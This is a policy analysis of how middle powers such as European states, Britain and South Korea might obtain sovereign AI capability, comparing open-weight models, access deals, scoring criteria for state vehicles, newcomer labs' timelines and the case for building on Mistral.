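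Open-weight models weaken the insurance argument. A country can download one today, store it, and keep enough chips at home to run it, all for much less than $300 million a year. Ukraine has done something like this, choosing Google's open-weight model Gemma for its national language model. A Ukrainian contribution to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* explains the choice by saying that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". Google can stop releasing new versions of Gemma but can't take back the one Ukraine has.

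The case for a domestic fast-follower depends heavily on whether good open-weight models keep coming. Abecassis and colleagues doubt they will, because they expect security agencies in the United States and China to push for an end to releases once open models become dangerous enough, as governments once restricted cryptography and nuclear technology. A country that had only downloaded models would then be stuck with an ageing one, while a country with a trained team could go on improving its own. The team would find this harder than before, since it also learns from what other developers publish. This is a decent reason to keep a trained team, but a much weaker one for announcing a national rival to Anthropic.

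Leicht concedes that having a follower has benefits, such as secure access for uses that don't need a frontier model and the freedom to train on confidential data. He thinks governments should encourage such companies through ordinary economic policy, but he objects to a big consolidated state project with that aim.

Some of his critics would start narrow and expand what works. A government might fund a model for a few demanding uses, and pay for something larger only if the team proves to be good. Cosine, a British example, is building a model for regulated work such as money-laundering checks. Abecassis and colleagues similarly describe their much larger partnership as "not all-or-nothing". They argue that even if it never reached the frontier, it would leave behind datasets, data centres and people who understand the technology, and its models would be useful in negotiations.

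Starting narrow limits the loss if a team performs badly. It is less convincing as a path to the frontier, because going from 57 chips to 3 million means building another organisation, and Leicht thinks time is running out to poach people who know how frontier labs work. Abecassis and colleagues concede in the blueprint that only frontier-competitive models would reduce the vulnerabilities that worry them most.

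The bargaining argument is stronger, because the model only has to be good enough that the state can tolerate waiting for better terms, and the other side has to know this.

Britain is the clearest case of a country considering a modest model. George Williamson, who runs the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, said in October that the UK needs its own AI because others could cut off foreign systems (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). In November the institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) set out a roadmap for a medium-sized British open-weight model. CETaS researchers had argued in an earlier study that future breakthroughs were unlikely to come from scale alone, and expected them to come from combinations of techniques, hybrid systems and specialised models (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to broaden AI strategy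 beyond scaling race*).

A medium-sized model is cheap enough to train on public machines, and a ministry could run it on its own servers. But the government would still need a reason to build one when free models of the same size exist. The model might be better at something Britain particularly needs, have training data that outsiders can inspect, or simply keep a British team in practice. Civil servants would ignore it if it were only a slightly worse general assistant. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* instead proposes a national lab for open-source AI to help the country get economic value from the technology.

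### Paying for access instead

A government can also leave building frontier models to others and use its money and influence to secure access to them. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), from a group of experts convened by the economist Monika Schnitzer, treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial. Europe could get that access from foreign suppliers or by building its own models, and the paper concentrates on foreign suppliers because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

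Leicht was one of the strategy's research leads, which is consistent with his essay. In it, he calls access deals and mutual dependence "our best shot" and reserves the $500 billion project for a world where they fail. Other advisers want both to build models and to secure access to those built elsewhere. The European Commission's expert forum discussed how to do each. In Britain, the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, included trusted access to leading models in its recommendations for a sovereignty plan, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan*.

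A guarantee is hard to enforce, since contracts did not help Fable 5's customers in June. A promise from Anthropic is worth little if the Commerce Department can override it, and a promise from one administration may not bind the next. An ally therefore needs some way to make a cut-off damaging for Washington.

In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, Guy Ward-Jackson suggests that middle powers bargain with the parts of the AI supply chain they control. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, Japan makes other chip-making equipment, and Canada and Norway have spare energy. A coalition would pool these assets and offer continued supply in return for access to frontier AI. If this worked, it would save $500 billion. If the coalition collapsed, its members would have learned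 before spending that money that they could not hold together for the larger project either. If it held for a while, they could reuse the alliance to build a lab.

Ward-Jackson acknowledges that past negotiations over export controls count against his argument. ASML's monopoly gave the Netherlands almost no leverage and attracted more American pressure, because the United States could retaliate over security, finance or trade. He replies that nobody has yet tried pooling. That is true, but the United States could still offer one member a better deal than the group can. He accepts this and points out that Leicht's coalition would break in the same way.

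Moving from bargaining for model access to building a lab may also be harder than Leicht hopes, because both depend on the same leverage. His project has to buy 3 million American chips, and he wants the coalition to threaten to restrict supplies of machines and memory if Washington blocks the sale. If the coalition had already used that threat to seek model access, it would be weaker the second time, and American companies would have had time to look for other suppliers. The threat is also probably more effective for chips than for models, because Nvidia wants to sell chips and has influence in Washington, whereas giving access to models would mean American officials handing over something they may regard as a weapon.

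Access deals can create dependence of their own. In a report described in The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, researchers at the Future Society, a policy organisation, warn that Europe's most serious AI dependencies may arrive "as gifts". Model access agreements and data-centre investments look generous at first, then make it harder to choose alternatives. A government that signs such a deal should at least keep the ability to run another supplier's model.

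Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *The smart second mover*, build a strategy around that ability. They doubt that model developers will keep most of the profits from AI, since several companies sell similar models and prices keep collapsing. The profits may go instead to firms that use AI well, and Europe has plenty of factories, hospitals and drug companies that could do so. They compare Europe's position to that of Germany and the United States in the nineteenth century, which had not invented Britain's industrial technology but were large enough to apply it.

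They propose that Europe cut regulation that slows adoption, subsidise companies that build AI into their production, and pool industrial and medical data that no foreign lab has. To keep suppliers interchangeable, they would require anyone selling a model in Europe to offer a standard interface, let customers take their fine-tuning data elsewhere, and do without exclusive contracts. The precedent is an EU payments law that forced banks to open their systems to new competitors.

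This is cheap, and much of it would be worth doing whatever else a government decides. But Garicano and Saa-Requejo write about who makes money from AI and do not discuss a government cutting off supply. Their standard interfaces would have helped in June, when the order applied only to Anthropic and a business able to switch could have moved to another American model the same afternoon. They would not help if Washington restricted all the American labs at once, because businesses would then need a model from outside the United States or one already running on machines in their own country.

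## By what criteria should the vehicles be compared?

A government that still wants its own model after considering freely downloadable models and access deals has to compare vehicles with different strengths. An existing lab may be faster, while a state lab may give the government more control. Eight criteria cover most of what matters.

### Eight criteria and how to measure them

| Criterion | Meaning | Possible measure |
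|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time to a first competitive model | Months from the funding decision to a model within a stated distance of the frontier |
| Recruitment | Ability to hire and keep people who have trained large models | Experienced staff signed up; share who leave each year |
| Spending | Ability to turn large sums into working compute and finished models | Share of planned chips running on schedule |
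| Private money | Access to investors and paying customers | Private money raised per euro of public money, without a state guarantee |
| Public control | The state's power to direct and inspect the work, and the public's power to hold someone responsible | Rights in law or contract, such as a veto over a sale or access for auditors |
| Security | Protection of weights and research from theft | Results of break-in attempts by hired testers |
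| Durability | Survival through changes of government | Months of funding that a new government could not cancel alone |
| Cost of stopping | What the state loses if it ends the programme | Money spent or promised, minus what the state could recover, at each review |

Comparisons of speed have to account for a moving frontier. A lab that promises to match today's best model in two years is promising a model that will be two years out of date. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* estimates that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the original $500 billion cost of a frontier project. This estimate is a guess based on another guess, but it suggests that a year lost to setting up an organisation could cost more than most governments would spend on a smaller programme. A health service waiting for a model in its own language would lose far less from the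 same delay.

Recruitment is hard to judge before a vehicle exists, because its founders can show only who has agreed to join. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, a proposal for a large European research institute, expect researchers to go where the compute is. If so, a government can partly judge how well a vehicle will recruit by how many chips it has ordered.

A big budget doesn't show that an organisation can spend it well, so a useful check is how much of the budget reaches a single training effort. Juijn and colleagues complain that European programmes scatter their money. Their example is a language-model scheme shared by sixteen countries, and they consider it unrealistic to build competitive models with less than €100 million divided among so many.

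Private money matters because competitors have so much of it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at nearly $286 billion in 2025, and projects that capital spending by five large American technology companies will exceed $700 billion in 2026. A vehicle with no investors or customers relies on its government's treasury to keep up. The experts the European Commission consulted stressed that private investment drives frontier development. They wanted Europe to remove barriers to growth capital, though they considered computing infrastructure and energy more urgent.

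A vehicle can offer either control or accountability without the other, though the two usually appear as one criterion. A secret state laboratory may obey its minister completely while the public learns nothing about it. A consortium that publishes its weights, data and code is easy to audit, but no government can take the published model back. If both matter to a programme, it should score them separately.

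Two of the criteria, durability and the cost of stopping, conflict because whatever protects a good programme from a hostile new government also protects a bad one. The members of Leicht's coalition would commit most of their resources in advance and could not easily take them back. SPRIND's competition instead releases money in stages. According to *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026), a team receives about €3 million for the first stage, €8 million for the second and €15.5 million for the third, and a jury can drop the team after each one. A failure in the first stage therefore costs about €3 million instead of €26.5 million.

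The cost of stopping also depends on what the money buys. Juijn and colleagues budget €31.5 billion over three years, of which about €24.5 billion goes on chips, networking and buildings. They argue that if the institute failed, it could rent out most of this to companies and academics. That is true while compute is scarce, but the chips lose value every time Nvidia releases a better one, and the institute could not recover the three years of salaries it had paid.

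### The criteria governments use

Official calls for proposals include only some of these criteria. IndiaAI's *Information Webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models* lists the team's capability, approach, timeline and milestones, use cases, and the project's scalability and financial viability. SPRIND's jury considers the approach, work plan, team and economic viability, including the team's potential to attract more funding. Neither list includes durability, security or the cost of stopping, although both programmes limit that cost by paying in instalments.

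The omission is reasonable for a call that chooses among applicants after the government has settled the form of the programme, but a government still deciding on that form needs those criteria. Proposals for new institutions cover them better. Juijn and colleagues name nine necessary features, including security at several levels and governance that is both agile and democratic. The International Center for Future Generations, the think tank that published their proposal, adds in *Frontier AI initiative* that the leaders of Europe's planned initiative need political as well as technical skill.

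Sometimes the requirements within one call conflict. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train a single model with at least 400 billion parameters. The model should outperform the state of the art on a range of tasks and be open to everyone. The winner gets up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputer network, for one year. It would have to compete with models such as Kimi K3, which has seven times the minimum number of parameters and whose developer was not limited to such a small share of a public network. Openness also makes it harder to charge for the model and so to pay for its successor.

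Calls can also contradict each other. SPRIND rules out teams whose main idea is to scale up existing methods or rebuild established models. A team planning a larger version of a familiar design could therefore meet the Commission's size requirement but be excluded by SPRIND. The proposals also disagree about whether to pursue existing methods. Juijn and colleagues say Europe shouldn't try to beat American companies at the current approach, while Leicht would use only that approach because no other is known to work.

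The Commission's call also shows how eligibility rules can decide the choice of vehicle before anyone scores a proposal. According to European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, applicants had to include at least one industrial company under EU control and have a track record with large models. Universities and research institutes could take part only as partners. A newly founded company had no track record, so it would have needed either an experienced partner or the organisers' agreement to count its founders' earlier work. Domyn, an existing Italian company, led the winning consortium, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

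### Why the aim sets the weights

The weight given to each criterion determines how much of one the government would trade for another. If speed counts twice as much as control, the government is willing to give up two points of control for one point of speed. Whether that is sensible depends on what the AI model is for.

For a programme that aims to match the frontier, speed and capital are the most important criteria. Competitors soon overtake a frontier model, so one that arrives late serves little of its purpose, and a vehicle without enough capital will never produce one. Control also matters, but less, because even full control over an obsolete model achieves little.

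Officials must be able to inspect an auditable public-service model, so control gets most of the weight. Schools and hospitals will also depend on the model for years, so the organisation that maintains it has to last.

A fast-follower also needs durability, because its subsidy may never end. For research into a new technical approach, the cost of stopping should carry a lot of weight, because most such projects will fail.

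### An illustrative score

The scores below are invented to show the method. They run from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on four of the criteria. "Capital" covers both public and private money.

| Vehicle | Speed | Capital | Control | Durability | Total for matching the frontier | Total for a public-service model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing lab | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | **3.55** | 2.80 |
| New multinational company | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.05 | 2.75 |
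| Public institute | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2.45 | **3.85** |
| *Weight for matching the frontier* | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | | |
| *Weight for a public-service model* | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | | |

Each total is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its weight. For the existing lab and the frontier aim, that is 4 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.15 = 3.55, the highest total. With the second set of weights, the public institute ranks first by more than a point, although the scores are the same.

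If the existing lab is no faster than a new company, perhaps because its team has never run anything near the necessary scale, its speed score drops from 4 to 2. Its total for the frontier then falls to 2.75, below the new company's 3.05. The totals are equal when the lab scores 2.75 for speed, so the lab needs a clear but not huge advantage over the company's speed score of 2.

Cutting the lab's capital score from 4 to 2 would also put the new company ahead, by 3.05 to 2.95. But the government partly decides how much capital the lab gets. The treasuries that would fund a new company well enough to score 5 could put the same money into an existing lab, whereas they can't buy that lab a head start it doesn't have. The choice therefore depends on whether an existing lab saves time.

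Speed hardly matters for the public-service model. The existing lab would score below the institute even with a 5 for speed, and would need a control score of about 4.3 to match it. A government that wanted to use a company for this aim should focus on securing control through the contract.

### Where scoring goes wrong

Adding up weighted scores assumes that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, which isn't always true. In the example, a public institute with a 1 for capital still gets 2.45 for matching the frontier, but it can't train a frontier model without chips, however high it scores for control. Here, a vehicle's other scores should count only if it reaches a minimum for capital.

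South Korea applied a veto of this kind in its programme to develop a national model, which funds several companies and drops some after each evaluation. In the first round, Digital Today reported, Naver Cloud's points put it in the top four of five teams, but the science ministry eliminated it for failing an independence test. The ministry allowed teams to use open-source components if they reset the weights and trained the model themselves. It also required that Korea be able to keep developing and using the model without outside interference, and that teams disclose their references and respect licences. The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two, so it opened a new call for a replacement.

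The second round, in August 2026, had a different problem. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) lists every team's results, so readers can test how much the weights mattered.

| Team | Global benchmark (25) | Korean benchmark (15) | Experts (35) | Professional users (15) | Public (10) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
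| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

Motif, a little-known start-up, had the best score on the global benchmark but came last overall and was eliminated. If the ministry had given that benchmark 40 points instead of 25 and reduced the other categories in proportion, Motif would have finished third and LG would have been eliminated instead. At 50 points, a defensible weight for a programme that aims at the frontier, Motif would have come first.

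Experts, professional users and the public all put Upstage third and Motif last. Together, their scores were worth up to 60 points. They may have agreed because Motif's model was worse to use, but the scores may also overlap, so that Motif lost points three times for one weakness. Motif complained that users knew which company had made each model and might have favoured famous names. Without the user tests, Motif would have been second, almost level with Upstage, and LG would have been last. The ministry could easily have settled much of this argument by hiding the companies' names from users.

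Scores for vehicles overlap. A lab with plenty of chips attracts researchers, and with both it will probably train a model sooner. Giving it separate high marks for capital, recruitment and speed may reward one advantage several times. A government can check for this by removing each criterion in turn and seeing whether the top-ranked vehicle changes.

People with a stake in the result often help design the scoring. Kim's *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation* (2026) reports that the Korean ministry revises its criteria every six months and settled the latest ones with the four competing teams, none of which objected beforehand. Consultation can catch unfair tests early, but it also gives competitors a chance to steer the test towards their strengths. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*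 (2026) reports that, after demands from the first round, the ministry gave 15 points instead of 10 to a category covering usability and contribution to the Korean AI ecosystem.

People who write proposals have even more freedom. Tan and colleagues rated the ways a country can obtain frontier AI on competitiveness, public value and sovereignty. National labs and research consortia failed on competitiveness but got full marks on the other two. Abecassis and colleagues adapted that table for their own blueprint. They replaced public value with financial viability, left out national labs and consortia, and added the multinational partnership they were proposing, which got the top mark on all three criteria. Financial viability is a good criterion, but the table isn't evidence that the partnership is the best option, because its advocates chose the criteria, the alternatives and the marks.

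One alternative is to judge without numerical scores. SPRIND tells its jury to look at the full picture and concentrate on a team's potential for a breakthrough instead of listing its weaknesses. This suits speculative research, where averaging sensible scores would tend to favour the least objectionable team. It would be a poor way to award a multibillion-euro contract, because a losing bidder would have no scores to check. Motif could at least show from its scores that it lost its place because of the user tests.

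## What is the case for building on an existing lab?

In the illustrative scoring for a frontier programme, an existing lab scored higher than a new company only if it was clearly faster. Supporters of using an existing lab think it would be, because people learn to train large models mainly by training them. A lab that has already done so has a team used to working together, tested code and prepared data. A new organisation might need a year or two to assemble these, while competitors improve every month. The existing lab also has customers and investors, whose money adds to the state's. The same public money should therefore buy a better model from an existing lab than from a new one.

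Much of this depends on how good the existing lab is, and middle powers don't have one at the frontier.

### What an experienced team knows

Anyone can read about how large models work, and developers of open-weight models publish their full designs. Papers are less helpful for learning how to keep thousands of chips working together for months, or which of a hundred possible experiments to run first.

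Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024. It traced most of them to hardware faults, and one broken chip can stop the whole run. Meta still kept the machines doing useful work more than 90 per cent of the time because its software found faults quickly and restarted training from a recent saved copy. A new team has to write such software or learn to use someone else's, and it will discover some of the faults only at full scale.

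Preparing data takes similar experience. Developers filter trillions of words, remove duplicates and decide how much of the training data should be code. They test different mixtures on small models, then must judge which results will hold for a model a hundred times larger. For post-training, they need many practice tasks with reliable automatic checks.

A lab that has all this can improve a model quickly. Mistral previewed its Large 4 model in October 2026, then spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, the stage in which software scores the model's attempts at tasks. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can do jobs by typing commands to a computer, rose from 28 to 41 per cent. A team that still had to build its practice tasks could hardly have done that in three weeks.

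But people take most know-how with them when they change jobs, so a new institution could acquire it by hiring from existing labs. The economist Sebastien Laye observes in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that nearly all leading research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Leicht calls hiring from such labs "somewhat legal industrial espionage", because researchers bring their old employer's methods with them.

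Leicht expects know-how to become harder to hire, because labs increasingly keep their own teams apart and AI agents are taking over work that once required researchers to share information. If he is right, this favours labs that already have the know-how. But the labs with the most valuable know-how are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A team that has trained a model on 4,000 chips has useful experience, but it hasn't yet learned what goes wrong on 100,000.

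### How long newcomers have taken

Several new companies have come near the frontier in under two years, which suggests that an existing organisation is not essential. In the table, "near-frontier" means that a model came close to the best public models of its day on common tests. The sums are rounded totals of announced funding.

| Newcomer | Start | First near-frontier model | Time taken | Money by then | Starting advantage |
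|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | About 26 months | About $1 billion | Founders from OpenAI, several of whom had worked on GPT-3 |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok-2, August 2024 | 17 months | Just over $6 billion | Researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and other labs |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | 10 months | About €490 million | Founders from DeepMind and Meta |
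| DeepSeek | July 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 17 months | No outside investment; its parent, a hedge fund, paid | The fund's engineers and about 10,000 chips |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 months | Meta's own cash, including $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI | Meta's chips, data and staff, plus very large pay offers |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | None by the end of 2025 | Over 18 months | $3 billion | OpenAI's former chief scientist |
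| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | None by the end of 2025 | Over 10 months | $2 billion | OpenAI's former technology chief and other staff |

Some of these dates are debatable. A stricter standard would date xAI's arrival at the frontier to Grok 3 in February 2025, by which time the company had raised about $12 billion.

Funding alone doesn't explain the results. Mistral was the fastest of the new companies and had less than a tenth of xAI's funding. Safe Superintelligence had six times Mistral's funding and released nothing, but this is weak evidence of failure because its founder had planned from the start to skip ordinary commercial products.

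Experienced people are a better explanation. Anthropic, xAI and Mistral all began with researchers who had built large models elsewhere. DeepSeek is a partial exception. It hired mainly young graduates of Chinese universities, but it inherited a large cluster and engineers who knew how to run it.

An existing organisation seems helpful but not necessary. Meta had the most to build on and produced the quickest result in the table, in nine months. But its existing organisation had just failed, as its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. Meta then created a new unit with new leaders and hired rivals' researchers at enormous cost. Its result therefore came from combining an existing company's resources with a largely new team at the top.

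The table probably makes the task look too easy, because it leaves out most of the companies that tried and gave up, and because getting near the frontier was cheaper in 2023 than it is now. Some successes were also brief. Inflection, an American start-up, raised about $1.5 billion and released a near-frontier model in March 2024, but Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff the same month. Leicht takes xAI's decision to rent Colossus to Anthropic as a sign that even firms close to the frontier see no business case for being second-best.

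A new institution with experienced founders might therefore need between ten months and two years to produce its first model once it has money and access to chips. Before that, the state would have to pass a law and agree a budget. An existing lab avoids this wait, but that is a large advantage only if its model would still be ahead when the new institution's first model appears.

### Mistral's models and computing power

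In Europe, people who argue for building on an existing lab nearly always mean Mistral. Arthur Mensch, previously at Google DeepMind, founded it in Paris with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. In February 2024 the company presented Mistral Large as second only to GPT-4 among models that developers could buy access to. Anthropic released a stronger model a week later, and Mistral has not been as close to the leading models since.

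Mistral's flagship in late 2026 is Mistral Large 4, which it previewed on 6 October and released as an open-weight model on 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each word fragment, which lowers the cost of running it. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres.

Independent tests put Mistral's Large 4 well behind the leading models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines results on coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single index. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57, Gemini 4 Argon 50 and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) gives Large 4's score as 26, on a minor update of the same index. The preview had scored 38 in early October, but on an older version with different tests, so the drop doesn't mean the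 model got worse. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that on the older version it was the best model from outside the United States and China, but trailed Chinese open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

The index doesn't convert points into months of lag. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed model in early December, and Mistral's model scores 20 points lower than Kimi, so Mistral's lag is almost certainly longer.

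Large 4 is much more competitive at programming. According to Mistral, it scored 19.7 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. The next-best open-weight model in the comparison, from DeepSeek, scored 19.3 per cent, but the comparison did not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out a few days later. In blind tests of coding answers, human graders preferred Large 4 to three leading Chinese models but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78 per cent of prompts.

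The cybersecurity results are harder to interpret. Large 4 had the highest score of any model, 82 per cent, on a test that asks models to reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Several leading closed models scored near zero because they refused the task, so Maier thinks the result partly reflects refusal policies. A government might still value a model that does not refuse its own security staff. On a broader cybersecurity index, Large 4 scored 51 per cent, behind two Chinese open-weight models at 56 and 57.

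Mistral got these results with very little computing power by the standards of the leading labs. The training run took about two months, according to 蕃新聞's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That comes to roughly 5.5 million GPU-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 chips could supply in a little over two days. At the hourly rate implied by Leicht's chip prices, this computing would cost about $15 million. Developing the model certainly cost more, since this figure leaves out experiments, failed runs, salaries and the extra weeks of training.

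Mensch plans to increase Mistral's computing capacity sixfold within a year. That would bring it to about 23,000 chips if Mistral now owns only as many as it used for Large 4, and more if it owns others. Mistral is also planning a campus near Paris with the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the Emirati state fund MGX and Nvidia. The partners intend to open it by 2028 and reach 1.4 gigawatts in 2030. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, that could power between 800,000 and 1.1 million chips. The announced investment of about €8.5 billion would pay for only about 100,000 at Leicht's prices, and Mistral may have to share the site.

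### Who pays for Mistral, and what public money would add

Mistral raised about €1.7 billion in September 2025, at a valuation of nearly €12 billion, and €3 billion a year later, at more than €21 billion. Samsung invested in the second round. Kaufmann (2026), in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*, cites reports that ASML held 11 per cent before the latest round. Unless ASML bought more shares in that round, its stake will have shrunk to nine or ten per cent. The French state has a smaller stake through Bpifrance, which has also invested in the campus. Foreign investors and the possibility of a sale can both be problems for a programme meant to secure independence, but a government can address some of these risks by contract.

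These sums are large compared with public programmes. SPRIND's whole competition costs €125 million. EFAI, a new non-profit lab that seven European states launched in Paris on 2 December, has €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Mistral raised nearly four times as much in one round. It still looks poor next to the American labs, since its €3 billion would rent Colossus for less than three months.

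Public money only sometimes goes further at an existing lab than at a new institution. It adds most when it funds work that private investors would not, such as training Mistral's models on less common European languages or letting auditors inspect the company's data. If investors would have paid for a project anyway, a grant saves them the expense and adds nothing to the model.

Computing time is probably the best example. EFAI is due to receive 100 million GPU-hours a year, about 18 times what Mistral used for Large 4's training run. An existing lab could use that time almost at once, whereas a new one would have to hire people first. It is uncertain how much better the resulting model would be, but a government with a few hundred million euros to spend will struggle to find a quicker way to get a decent model trained in Europe.

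The state would also have to decide what it was paying for, because the weights of Mistral's Large 4 are already free to download and a ministry can run them on its own machines. The licence restricts only companies that want to offer the model as a service, which need a separate agreement. A subsidy makes sense if it leads to a better successor or keeps the team in Europe.

Kaufmann quotes Bernhard Rohleder, head of the German digital industry association Bitkom, who wants governments to act as anchor customers. In its policy playbook, Mistral also proposes measures that cost governments little: an EU-wide work visa for AI specialists with a decision in 15 working days, funding for 500 joint PhDs a year between universities and companies, and simpler rules for firms that operate in several member states. Most of this would help a new institution just as much, so it is no reason to prefer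 Mistral.

### Is Mistral Europe's only candidate?

*Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance*, an essay in the newsletter Letters from Prometheus, makes the boldest case for Mistral. It argues that Europe needs its own general-purpose model and that no other European company is close to being able to build one. It also argues that a new company could not catch up, because the gaps between the leading developers stay fairly constant and late entrants such as xAI have struggled to close them. The essay therefore proposes that European countries jointly pay for a five-gigawatt data centre by 2030 and receive a stake in Mistral's success. It also proposes requiring European governments to buy from a European provider.

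Mistral does have the strongest general-purpose models in Europe. Other companies, such as Aleph Alpha, have useful teams but nothing comparable.

The claim that late entrants can't catch up is harder to use in Mistral's favour, because Mistral is a late entrant too. If the gaps stay constant, it will also remain behind. The proposed solution is a far larger data centre, but a new company could use one too, so Mistral's contribution is its team. The newcomers' record suggests that a good team is worth between ten months and two years of work, which is a decent reason to back Mistral but doesn't make it Europe's last chance. A government that believes it has only one candidate will also negotiate terms from a weak position.

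*Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute in October 2026 over whether Europe should build frontier models at all. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the head of Legora, a legal AI company, argued that Europe would gain more from using frontier AI than from building it. Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch had called the idea of leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake" in an essay on 15 October. Five days later he warned that Europe would get "leftovers".

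Mensch expects AI to add to the more than €260 billion a year that Europe already pays American cloud and software companies. He also points out that the owner of a closed model decides its price, what customers may use it for and how long each version stays available. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agrees and gives the example of software engineering, where companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of salaries. Without European models, that money goes to the United States.

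Both men run companies that develop AI models, so they would benefit if governments agreed with them. Their argument about closed models is still sound, and the June cut-off supports it, but it applies much less to open-weight models, which European firms can already run themselves. The arguments also don't favour Mistral over a new European lab, which could also keep the revenue in Europe.

On 2 December, eight European groups pledged to work together on AI projects: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, Mistral and ASML plan to develop computing capacity for advanced models. BMW, Siemens and Mistral plan to build models for designing and testing vehicles, and Airbus and Mistral plan to use AI to work on a lower-emission aircraft.

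This is good evidence that existing labs bring customers. A new institution would take years to get engineers at Airbus and BMW to share their problems and data. But the work on cars and aircraft calls for specialised models, which could pull Mistral's researchers away from general-purpose ones. The French presidency estimates that the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP at some time between 2030 and 2035, but this is an upper limit from a government promoting the pledge.

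The pledge also fits the view of Lennart Kuhn of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, who argues in Kaufmann's article that a European provider can develop advantages in data sovereignty, regulatory compliance and control over infrastructure. He doesn't think the key question is whether Mistral can overtake the Americans in the short term. The advantages he lists matter a lot for a public-service model, but they would do very little to help Mistral match the frontier.

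### Leicht's objection that these labs have lost credibility

Leicht thinks companies like Mistral and Cohere are the wrong foundation for a frontier project. Because they haven't reached the frontier, he regards them as "an insufficient model" for a much larger organisation. He also expects the best researchers to refuse to join a continuation of what they see as failed players, even if they share its ambitions. A programme built around an existing European brand would then have money and chips but lack the staff who matter most.

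His June budget of $25 billion for buying the useful half of the middle powers' AI sector already looks too small. Mistral's valuation has nearly doubled since then, and buying Mistral alone would use up almost all of the budget.

Leicht's first point weakens the case for an existing lab less than it seems to. He wants his own project to resemble a private company with powerful founders, because that is the only structure known to produce frontier models. Mistral already has that structure. It lacks money, chips and perhaps top researchers, and a government programme could supply the money and chips without replacing the company.

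Mistral's supporters can therefore reply that it had too little compute. The 5.5 million GPU-hours behind Large 4 are strong evidence, since no lab could match the frontier on so little. But some Chinese labs have also had restricted access to the best chips, and their models still beat Mistral's on the general index. Those labs may still have had more compute than Mistral, and some may have relied on distillation. Compute probably explains most of the gap between Mistral and Anthropic, but less of the gap between Mistral and Moonshot.

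The point about recruitment is more serious, though Leicht offers no survey or hiring figures to support it. Mistral's rising valuation suggests that investors don't see a failed company, but researchers may judge it differently. After Llama 4, Meta recruited leading researchers by offering some of them tens of millions of dollars and plenty of chips, so money can evidently overcome a poor reputation. But Meta also gave the recruits a new unit and new leaders, and few would probably have come to work under the old ones. A government could ask Mistral for something similar, such as a separate frontier team whose head comes from a leading lab.

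Another reply is that a new institution would eventually hire the same people. This is true of many engineers, since Leicht plans to take over the existing teams. But the senior researchers he wants most work at American labs, so Mistral doesn't have them either. A government can test this part of the dispute before it spends much by asking twenty or thirty of these researchers whether they would join Mistral, a new lab or neither, and on what terms.

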